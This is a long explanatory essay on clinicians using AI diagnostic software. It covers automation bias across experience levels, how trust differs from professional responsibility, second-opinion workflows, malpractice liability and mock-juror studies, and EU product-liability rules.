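The formula implies that less accurate doctors should improve more with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared readers by experience in 13 studies, and several of these suggest that less experienced readers gained more. In one study with 18 readers, AI raised sensitivity for lung nodules among those with under five years of experience to about the level of those with ten years or more. However, many of the experience groups in the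 review contained only one reader.

A much larger experiment found no such pattern. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. They estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

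Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. The researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups. Errors fell by 0.07 points in the group expected to gain more and by 0.09 in the group expected to gain less, and both confidence intervals ran from a small loss to a gain of nearly 0.4 points. The accuracy of the AI's predictions made more difference.

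Yu and colleagues divided experience at the median of six years, so their comparison is weak evidence about doctors with 30 years in practice. They also measured changes in accuracy, not willingness to use the device, and a radiologist who dislikes a tool might still benefit greatly from it.

Skill without AI didn't reliably predict the benefit either, although the overall estimate leaned in the direction the formula implies. Yu and colleagues show how easily researchers could have found a false link. A radiologist who does unusually badly on a set of scans by chance will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. The same problem may affect the comparison of the two lung cancer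 radiologists, in which only the one with the lower starting score improved significantly with AI.

AI can help specialists with some cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. A senior doctor who says she has nothing to learn from a device may be wrong about difficult scans, even if she is right about routine ones.

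### Earlier tools and the fear of blame

Some senior clinicians distrust AI because they remember software that disappointed them. Computer-aided detection (CAD) became common in American breast screening in the 2000s, but large studies later found that it did not make screening more accurate. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with CAD and might therefore be prejudiced against AI. The study's analysis therefore accounted for radiologists' experience with such tools.

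A radiologist who remembers CAD has good reason to ask for evidence that new software performs better in practice, but less reason to reject software that uses different methods and may have passed better tests. The 23 clinicians in England interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications* (2024) did not trust existing software that interprets ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but they were positive about newer AI. The group included junior doctors, so disappointment with older tools is not confined to senior staff. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, so using a poor tool may not teach them to distrust it.

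Senior doctors may also hesitate because they are responsible for other people's decisions as well as their own. A consultant, for example, has to consider what happens if a trainee she supervises follows a wrong output. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies here measured fear of blame at different ranks.

Fear of blame can also make doctors act on a device's findings. Two radiologists in the Munich experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the software flagged, even if they doubted it was there, because of possible legal consequences. Another said that such findings make referring doctors uneasy, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the software. A radiologist with these worries might reasonably prefer not to have the software, yet act on its findings once the hospital has installed it.

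In *AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch says that automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. If he is right, some of what looks like reluctance in senior doctors may be the care their position requires.

### When the device is wrong

The Dutch interviewees had a different worry about younger clinicians, who are developing their expertise while AI is already in use and may be less critical of it. In the best-known experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists placed each mammogram in a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the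 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

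We cannot assume that radiologists would make as many mistakes at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. It gave ten correct answers, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then got 30% of the main set wrong.

Kim and colleagues later tested commercial aneurysm software in Munich and also found that experience offered some protection against its errors. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the 20 scans. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the relevant spot in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarm, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

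The inexperienced readers also benefited most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other groups already found at least 94% of the aneurysms without help. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting person could have changed the results considerably. Still, the experiment illustrates how keeping AI away from junior staff to protect them from its errors could also deprive them of its help.

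Clinicians at every level may find it harder to catch disease that an AI has missed than to recognize its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report, describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers used a commercial tool. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The report does not divide the results by experience, so we cannot tell whether senior readers missed fewer of these cancers.

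Junior doctors can also read an image correctly but follow the software when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. A supervisor who checked only their reading of the mammogram would have missed the mistake.

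The pneumothorax researchers recommend that junior doctors use AI with training and oversight. That oversight will be weaker if the senior doctor has already seen the software's output, since even very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The senior doctor can give a more independent opinion by reading the scan before seeing the output or the junior's conclusion. This takes more time, so a department might reserve it for cases where a mistake would be serious, including some scans the software has not flagged.

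## Why can a clinician trust a device and still hesitate to answer for the decision?

One of the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues said that doctors can trust a device but still have to take responsibility for their decisions, and asked how they can "feel okay with that responsibility when it's not your own thought". The researchers write that studies of trust in AI have not sufficiently addressed this point, and they suggest that future research examine responsibility as distinct from trust.

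Trust is an attitude towards the device. A radiologist can trust the bleed software for large bleeds but not for small ones, and she can stop trusting it after an update. But she is professionally responsible for her decision about the patient, however much or little she trusts the software.

Trust based on good evidence can change what counts as due care. If the software has proved reliable on patients like hers, it may be reasonable for a clinician to spend less time on a scan it hasn't flagged. She would still have to answer for reading the scan quickly, but she would have a better justification. Having to answer for a bad outcome also doesn't mean she was at fault, because a careful decision can turn out badly.

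### Trusting or distrusting, following or overriding

Radiologists may override software they trust or follow software they distrust. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | She follows the software | She overrides the software |
|---|---|---|
| **She trusts it** | It raises no flag, so she reads the scan quickly and reports no bleed. | It flags blood left over from yesterday's operation, and she reports no new bleed. |
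| **She distrusts it** | She thinks the flag is false but orders a repeat scan because the protocol requires one. | She thinks the flag is false, like most of that week's flags, and reports no bleed. |

If the radiologist who read quickly missed a small bleed, she can point to the software's good record, but her colleagues may ask whether that record included small bleeds. The radiologist who recognised the old blood has a reason specific to this patient, and she can still trust the software for other patients.

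The radiologist who orders the repeat scan acts as if she trusted the software, and the hospital's records would look the same if she did. Two of the Munich radiologists expected to do something similar with flagged aneurysms because of the possible legal consequences. Acting this way leaves a clinician in an awkward position because she can't say she believed the device, though she can say she followed the protocol. That may be a good answer if the protocol exists to catch bleeds that radiologists wrongly dismiss.

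The radiologist who dismisses the flag because the software raised false alarms that week has the weakest justification. Her poor opinion of the software is some reason to doubt the flag, but she also needs to have looked at the place it marked.

### The argument behind the unease

Answering for a decision involves giving reasons for it. A radiologist who finds a bleed herself can point to the white crescent and explain why she thinks it is blood. If she relies on an opaque device, she cannot see how it reached its output, so the only reason she can give is that the device is usually right. That reason is the same for every patient, including those for whom the device is wrong. She therefore has to answer for a judgement she cannot defend in the particular case.

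Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors are justified in believing a system's output if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time, a theory called computational reliabilism. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff don't have to understand the calculation, but they need evidence that the program is reliable. This evidence can come from tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that a result is not a quirk of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

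*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and AI. It calls the reasons that reliability provides "defeasible", meaning that other evidence can overturn them. For example, a radiologist can believe a flag because the software is reliable, then stop believing it when she learns that the patient had an operation the day before.

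Durán and Jongsma think that being justified in believing something is not enough to justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. If the predicted risk is high, some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, yet they make different decisions. This partly answers the Dutch interviewee, because the doctor still has to think through whether to treat or wait, even though the prediction came from the algorithm.

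### Is "usually right" the only reason she has?

A clinician can also say more about a particular patient than the argument behind the unease implies. Suppose the bleed software raises 90 flags in a month and 81 of them (90%) are right. Eighty of the flags are for ordinary patients, and 76 of these (95%) are right. The other ten are for patients who have just had brain surgery, and only five of these (50%) are right.

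A radiologist who knows only the overall figure would treat all the flags alike. One who knows both figures can explain why she accepted a flag for one patient and doubted it for another. She doesn't know how the software works, so she can't say why it flagged a particular scan, but she can show that the patient belongs to a group for which its flags are usually right. How well she can defend her decision therefore depends partly on whether her hospital has collected such figures.

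Evidence of reliability can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory raises the risk in one postal district, and the algorithm has learned that people who live there have a higher risk. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overestimating the danger for residents, and some may have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody finds out how a removed tumour would have developed.

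Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials, not the evidence Durán and Jongsma rely on, can reveal such overtreatment. That seems too strong, since a hospital that knew about the factory could check the algorithm's results for that district. But Véliz and colleagues are right that a doctor's reason for believing a result can disappear without her knowing.

### Depending on other people's knowledge

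Doctors routinely act on other people's judgements. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to think that someone else does. A surgeon depends on a pathologist in this way when she removes a tumour because the pathologist found cancer in the biopsy. She could not operate if relying on someone else's judgement were reason enough not to act.

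However, the surgeon can phone the pathologist and ask what he saw. The pathologist has reasons for his diagnosis, signs the report and answers for it. The developers of the bleed software can explain how they trained and tested it, but may not be able to say why it flagged a particular scan. Hardwig's argument therefore supports believing the people who say the software is reliable. It gives less support to treating the software as another expert, because there may be nobody who has the reasons for its result.

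A surgeon who relies on a pathologist shares responsibility for the decision with them, but a radiologist who relies on software cannot share it, even though the software does part of the work. This difference may explain much of clinicians' unease.

### When the output is a verdict

The same is true of a laboratory analyser, and doctors act on its results every day without apparent unease. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. One difference, apart from the evidence that a result is accurate, is how much the doctor still has to do with it. A high potassium value is only a measurement of the potassium in the sample. Before treating the patient, the doctor has to consider for herself whether damaged blood cells have distorted the result, which drugs the patient takes and what the heart tracing looks like.

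"Bleed" or "no bleed" leaves less for her to do, and "give antibiotics" leaves less still. A verdict can also include a value judgement that somebody else has made. Suppose that the software estimates the probability of a bleed, *p*, and that missing a bleed does harm *M* while a false alarm does harm *F*. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should raise a flag when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

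If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a scan is a bleed probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. The device would flag a scan with a 7% probability at the second threshold but not at the first. A radiologist who accepts "no flag" as the answer also accepts someone's view of how bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm, perhaps without knowing what that view was.

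Véliz and colleagues raise this problem for treatment advice. An opaque system that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Neither the doctor nor the patient can examine those assumptions, and the patient may not share them. In reply to an earlier version of this worry, Durán and Jongsma argue that the problem is a lack of choice rather than opacity. They suggest that the system rank several suitable treatments and that doctors discuss the risks and side effects with the patient. This would help, but a ranking also depends on values, so the patient needs to know what criteria the system used to rank the treatments.

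Measurements and verdicts overlap. Laboratories mark values as high or low, and some tests report only a positive or negative result. A developer can also make a device's output more like a measurement by showing an accurate probability alongside the flag. Several of the Dutch clinicians wanted to see how certain a model was.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He illustrates the difference with a thief and a patient. The thief has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. The patient, who is in pain, relies on the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Only the patient trusts the person he relies on.

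Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways, and Hatherley argues that AI cannot be trusted on any of them. On some accounts, we trust people because we think they care about our interests or bear us goodwill, and AI has no motives. On others, we trust people when we believe they *ought* to do something and also expect that they will. People who then fail to do it may deserve blame, but it makes no sense to blame a program for a wrong diagnosis. Hatherley concludes that "trustworthy AI" can only mean reliable AI.

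One reply is that we may trust a medical AI system indirectly, because we trust the people who develop and regulate it. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, adopts this idea from Starke and colleagues. Developers and regulators have motives, and we can blame them. Clinicians who trust a device because it is certified may have this kind of trust in mind.

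Another reply is to define trust more modestly. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that international experts agreed that trusting AI means giving it discretionary power over a particular healthcare task. By that definition, a hospital trusts the bleed software when it lets the software decide which scan a radiologist opens next.

Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means being willing to rely on an output without fully checking it, a radiologist can trust software. Hatherley's argument about blame matters however we define trust. Only people and organisations can answer for a mistake, so when a device takes over part of a clinician's task, responsibility for that part has to stay with the clinician or pass to another person or organisation.

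### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers fear that nobody will be responsible for a device's mistakes. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control and predict what it does. He thought that if a machine learns its own rules and changes them during use, nobody may have enough control over it to be blamed fairly. If a device missed a bleed, the developers could say they never wrote the rule that failed, and the radiologist could say she had no way of knowing it would fail.

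Durán and Jongsma reject the related claim that doctors cannot be responsible for results they don't understand. In their view, a doctor can know enough about a machine to be responsible for using it, including for mistakes it causes, without knowing its inner workings. They add that we don't demand a full account of the thinking behind a doctor's diagnosis, and usually accept an explanation given afterwards.

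Matthias's argument also applies less well to medical devices than to machines that keep learning. *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with a specialist at a regulator and three people from a device manufacturer, reports that software that "learns on the job" is considered too risky for the medical device market. When software stays the same between updates, the manufacturer can test the version that hospitals will use. It still cannot predict every error, but it can estimate how often errors will happen and warn users about them. The radiologist doesn't know which outputs will be wrong, but she knows that some will be, and that is enough to make her responsible for how she uses the software.

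The Dutch interviewee's worry is almost the opposite of Matthias's, because the interviewee assumed that the doctor would be responsible and asked how to live with that. This burden can be unfair even if there is no responsibility gap. Suppose a department buys the software, sets the threshold and allows radiologists two minutes for each scan the software doesn't flag. If a radiologist misses a bleed under those conditions, she should answer for her reading and her managers for the time limit. McGarry and colleagues cite Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that developers and clinicians should share responsibility for harm.

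### AI as a second opinion

Having the doctor decide first is one way to make the decision more her own. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that a doctor make a diagnosis and then compare it with the AI's. If the two agree, she can go ahead. If they differ, she should consult another doctor, on the reasoning that disagreement gives her more to justify, whether she keeps her diagnosis or changes it.

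The rule would address much of the Dutch interviewee's concern. A doctor who agrees with the device already has her own reasons for the diagnosis, and if she disagrees with it, she gets the opinion of someone who can explain it and answer for it. In the American study of software for blood clots in the lungs, the radiologist and the software disagreed on about 33 scans in every 1,000, so the extra work might be manageable there. But a small hospital may have no second radiologist to ask at night.

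Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor should also have to justify her decision when the AI agrees with her. Agreement can be misleading. If a doctor and a device each get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 180 cases and agree on 820, and only ten of the agreed diagnoses will be wrong. If they instead tend to err on the same cases, and are both wrong on 50, they will disagree on only 100, so there will be fewer second opinions. But 50 of the 900 agreed diagnoses will be wrong, and under Kempt and Nagel's rule nobody will look at them again.

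The rule also depends on the doctor making a diagnosis before seeing the machine's output. In a shorter account, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to look at the output first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest designing systems that respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, or appealing to doctors' ethics. The design seems safer, because an output can influence doctors without their noticing. However, it would not suit software that decides which scan the radiologist reads first.

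### Two views of the doctor's job

Medical students in Germany disagreed about how far a doctor must check a device that works well. Funer et al. (2024) interviewed 15 students in their fourth or fifth year at one university hospital, for an average of 56 minutes each. The students discussed two imaginary uses of AI, one guiding surgeons during abdominal operations and the other predicting the course of chronic kidney disease. All of them wanted scientific proof that a system was beneficial before doctors used it, but they made two different lines of argument about what should happen once that proof existed.

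They call the first type of clinician "the one relying". This clinician accepts that medicine always involves some errors and chooses whatever causes the fewest. If studies show that doctors do better with the system, using it is the rational choice, even for a patient who ends up worse off. The clinician needs to know that a suitable body has checked the evidence, but not how the system works. In this view, the clinician is not accountable for harm the system causes, provided the evidence supported its use and the patient knew the risks.

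"The one controlling" wants the same proof but also feels obliged to check each recommendation against the individual patient. This clinician needs to know something about machine learning, the data behind the system and how the system reached its recommendation. One student thought that a doctor might also need enough experience to make the decision without AI. A doctor who misses an error that a proper check would have revealed is to blame, and one student called it malpractice to trust the machine blindly.

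The researchers name two students who clearly fit the first type and six who clearly fit the second. Some of the others combined the two. The student who spoke of malpractice also said that doctors have to give up the idea of never making mistakes. The study had few participants, all from one university, so these numbers don't show which view is more common among doctors. The students also had little clinical experience and almost none with AI, so they were describing the doctors they hoped to be.

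A clinician who relies on the system is in a stronger position if we separate responsibility from fault. She has to answer for using it, and "it gives patients the best chance" may be a very good answer. But that answer is incomplete unless she has also considered whether this patient resembles those in the studies.

The controlling clinician's checks can do harm as well as good. Suppose a system is wrong for six patients in 100, and a doctor who checks every recommendation catches three of those errors. If she also wrongly overrides three of the 94 correct recommendations, the total is back to six errors. If she wrongly overrides five, the total is eight, two more than if she had followed the system every time. She may still feel more comfortable with the eight errors because she made more of the decisions herself, so her comfort is a poor guide to whether she is meeting her responsibility.

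Practising clinicians in England also thought responsibility would stay with them, but they seemed less troubled by it. Eight obstetricians and five midwives discussed an AI system, then in development, that would use a baby's heart rate during labour to assess the risk to the baby. They wanted above all to know it was accurate, and some said an accurate system would give them more confidence in their decisions. Many still believed the final responsibility should be theirs. One obstetrician pointed out that a doctor could not tell a court that the computer had said everything was fine.

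None of these clinicians had used the system, so they too were predicting their reactions. They wanted to examine the research behind it themselves, including which patients it had covered. They expected to have their own reasons for relying on the system, which may be why responsibility worried them less than it worried the Dutch interviewee. Four other Dutch interviewees were also unworried, because clinicians would remain in control of the decision, but the interviewer had asked them about AI creating distance between doctors and patients, not about responsibility for errors.

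*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one, computer scientists, clinicians, patients and carers discussed AI for diagnosing high blood pressure in the lungs, and a main theme was that responsibility lies with specialist clinicians. The view that clinicians remain responsible therefore has support outside the profession. No study here measured trust and unease about responsibility separately in the same people, so it is still unknown how many clinicians feel uneasy about being responsible.

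### Would explanations remove the unease?

If a clinician hesitates because they cannot give reasons for a device's output, an explanation might supply those reasons. Röber and colleagues showed the Dutch clinicians three kinds of explanation. Feature importance scores show how much each piece of information raised or lowered the prediction. For example, a tool might start from an average risk of 10%, add six points for the patient's age and nine for a blood-thinning drug, and subtract three because the patient has no headache, which gives 22%. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "without the blood thinner, the risk would be low". The third kind was a model made of simple rules that the clinician can read.

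The clinicians generally preferred the scores because they were quick to understand, but some found them too simple to believe for a complex decision. The rules gave them a greater sense of control and something concrete to base a decision on, which is close to what the worried interviewee lacked. But two of the ten who discussed the methods thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

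An explanation can also misstate the reasons for a device's output. Durán and Jongsma point out that the explanation of an opaque model often comes from a second program, and the user has to trust that this program describes the model correctly. Even a correct explanation may not show whether the output is right. The scores in the example add up to 22%, but the patient's true risk could be quite different.

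Röber and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations did not help people identify incorrect predictions, and a third in which even data scientists relied too heavily on AI when it came with explanations. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency might make clinicians less complacent, because they would be easier to hold accountable for their decisions.

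Explanations are most useful when they direct a clinician to something she can judge for herself. If a heat map highlights a faint crescent along the skull, the radiologist can look at it and decide whether it is blood. If she then reports a bleed, she does so because of the crescent, and the decision is her own even though the software prompted it. If she sees nothing unusual in the highlighted area, she knows where the software detected something but not what it was, and she must again rely on the software's track record.

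She gets even less help when the software misses a bleed, because a program that marks only suspicious areas leaves the scan unmarked. She has to read the scan herself to have her own reason for reporting it as clear.

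## Who is held responsible when a clinician follows or overrides a device?

A radiologist who misses a bleed may be able to justify her decision to colleagues and still face a claim from the patient. Whether she trusted the software matters little in court. The patient's lawyers will ask whether she took as much care as a competent radiologist would have, and whether the patient is worse off because she didn't. Courts have answered these questions many times for ordinary missed diagnoses but hardly ever for decisions involving an AI medical device, so lawyers are mostly predicting how the existing rules will apply.

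### What a patient has to prove

Most claims against clinicians are for negligence. The patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt once treatment has begun. The patient must also show that the clinician breached this duty by falling below the legal standard of care, and that the breach caused the patient harm.

In England, the standard of care comes from *Bolam* (1957), which protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. American states word the standard differently, but juries usually hear experts describe what competent physicians do in the same situation. A wrong diagnosis is not a breach by itself, because careful radiologists miss some bleeds.

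A claim against a careless radiologist can still fail if the claimant cannot prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose that 70% of patients with a type of bleed survive if surgeons operate at once, and 30% if the diagnosis is a day late. Of 100 patients diagnosed late, 70 die, and 40 of those would have lived with prompt surgery (assuming that the delay saves nobody). A dead patient's family can therefore show a 57% probability that the delay caused the death (40 ÷ 70), which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If prompt surgery saved only 50%, the probability would be 29% (20 ÷ 70), and the claim would normally fail. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, but the House of Lords refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

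The clinician does not always pay when a claim succeeds. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a patient of a British public hospital normally sues the hospital trust. Many American physicians are not hospital employees and rely on their own insurance.

### Eight combinations

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to AI. They imagine software that recommends either standard care or an unusual treatment, and the recommendation may be right or wrong for the patient. The doctor then follows the advice or overrides it and gives the alternative.

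| The software's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No harm, no liability | Harm, liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Harm, not liable | No harm, no liability |
| Unusual care, and right | No harm, no liability | Harm, not liable |
| Unusual care, but wrong | Harm, liable | No harm, no liability |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she departed from standard care. The software's accuracy determines whether the patient is harmed, but not whether the doctor is liable. Price and colleagues point out that a doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. She would then lose the benefit of the software whenever it was right and standard care was wrong.

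The four "no harm" results rest on settled law, since a patient who was not harmed has no negligence claim. The protection for standard care is also well established, but not absolute. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a court in Washington State found two eye specialists negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, even though specialists did not routinely test people of her age.

Courts have not settled whether a doctor can defend unusual treatment by pointing to an AI recommendation, or how good a device must be before it is negligent not to use it. *Hinlicky v Dreyfuss* (2006), from New York's highest court, involved an issue fairly close to the first question. A patient had died after an operation, and her anaesthetist explained that he had used a published flow chart to decide that she didn't need more heart tests beforehand. The court held that the jury could see the chart as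 an illustration of his reasoning. But a doctor can go through a flow chart step by step and check that each answer fits the patient, which is not possible with an opaque model.

The table also suits treatment better than diagnosis. For a head scan, the standard of care is to read it as a competent radiologist would, whatever the software reports. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag is in breach only if a competent colleague would have seen the bleed or investigated further. If she and the software both miss a plainly visible bleed, she can't use the lack of a flag as a defence, because her job was to read every scan.

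The radiologist's notes from the time may then matter a great deal. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes that clinicians document when they rely on AI or override it, and that hospitals record the version that ran, its output and any sign of uncertainty. Without those records, a court may be unable to work out what the radiologist saw.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

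Juries decide many malpractice trials in the United States, so researchers have given invented cases to members of the public. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on a situation much like the one in the table. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a case in which software advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The software recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

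When the software recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, which fits the table. But when the software recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar advantage. Price and colleagues would expect that doctor to be safe from liability, but a jury may protect her less than the legal rule suggests.

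In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with 73% when AI had found the bleed and 50% when AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the corresponding figures were about 65%, 79% and 64%.

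A correct flag therefore made the radiologist's mistake look worse. A miss by the AI as well did little to excuse it, and the small drops from 56% to 50% and from 65% to 64% could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI made mistakes, which tended to help the radiologist. So a hospital that has measured how many of the software's flags are false on its own wards may have evidence that helps its defence as well as its staff.

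An experiment in *Nature Health* (March 2026) tested whether the order of a radiologist's work affects how jurors judge her. The 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI result. If each version went to half of the jurors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

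The patient's injury was the same in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Jurors may have taken the first reading as proof that she had used her own judgement, or the second as proof that she had taken the flag seriously. A department that adopted this workflow could expect some legal benefit, but the result is not evidence that it would find more bleeds.

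### Do such verdicts push clinicians to agree?

A radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to act on flags she didn't believe. If she overrides a flag and is wrong, the record will show that the device flagged what she missed. An unnecessary repeat scan inconveniences the patient, and somebody else usually pays for it. At a clinic where ten out of eleven flags are false, she might send ten people for unnecessary scans to protect herself against one claim.

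The pressure is much weaker when the software finds nothing. Mock jurors were hardly more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, so a radiologist gains little legal protection by accepting "no flag" and reading quickly. The likely result is more follow-up of false alarms, rather than automation bias both when the software flags something and when it doesn't.

These experiments measured what jurors think, but not what radiologists do. Even the Munich radiologists who mentioned legal consequences were predicting their own behaviour. Mock jurors also decide alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore best used to compare versions of a case, and are a poor forecast of how often a radiologist would lose.

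Some lawmakers have noticed the pressure on clinicians to agree with AI devices. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California enacted a law this year requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. Such a law may help a radiologist whose managers question her overrides, but it does not settle how a jury should treat an override that turned out to be wrong.

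### Claims against makers in the European Union

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it easier for European patients to claim against the company that made a device. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive, which still covers older products.

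Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She must prove that the device was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A missed bleed alone would not prove a defect, because software with an advertised sensitivity of 95% will miss one bleed in 20 even when it works as promised. The patient would have a better case if the manufacturer knew that its software missed half of all bleeds after brain surgery and didn't warn hospitals.

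Patients seldom have access to that kind of information, so the directive also changes the rules of evidence:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

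A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates it controls or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. A CE mark does not prevent a patient from making a claim.

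Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may limit this defence. The outcome of a claim over an unforeseeable error may therefore depend on the country.

The directive does not cover a patient's claim that a doctor or hospital used a device carelessly. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have required disclosure of evidence and created a presumption about causation, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. These claims therefore remain under national law, which often has no rules on AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a 2025 World Health Organization survey of its European region found that only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an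 error.

Hospitals will also have duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, summarises them. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

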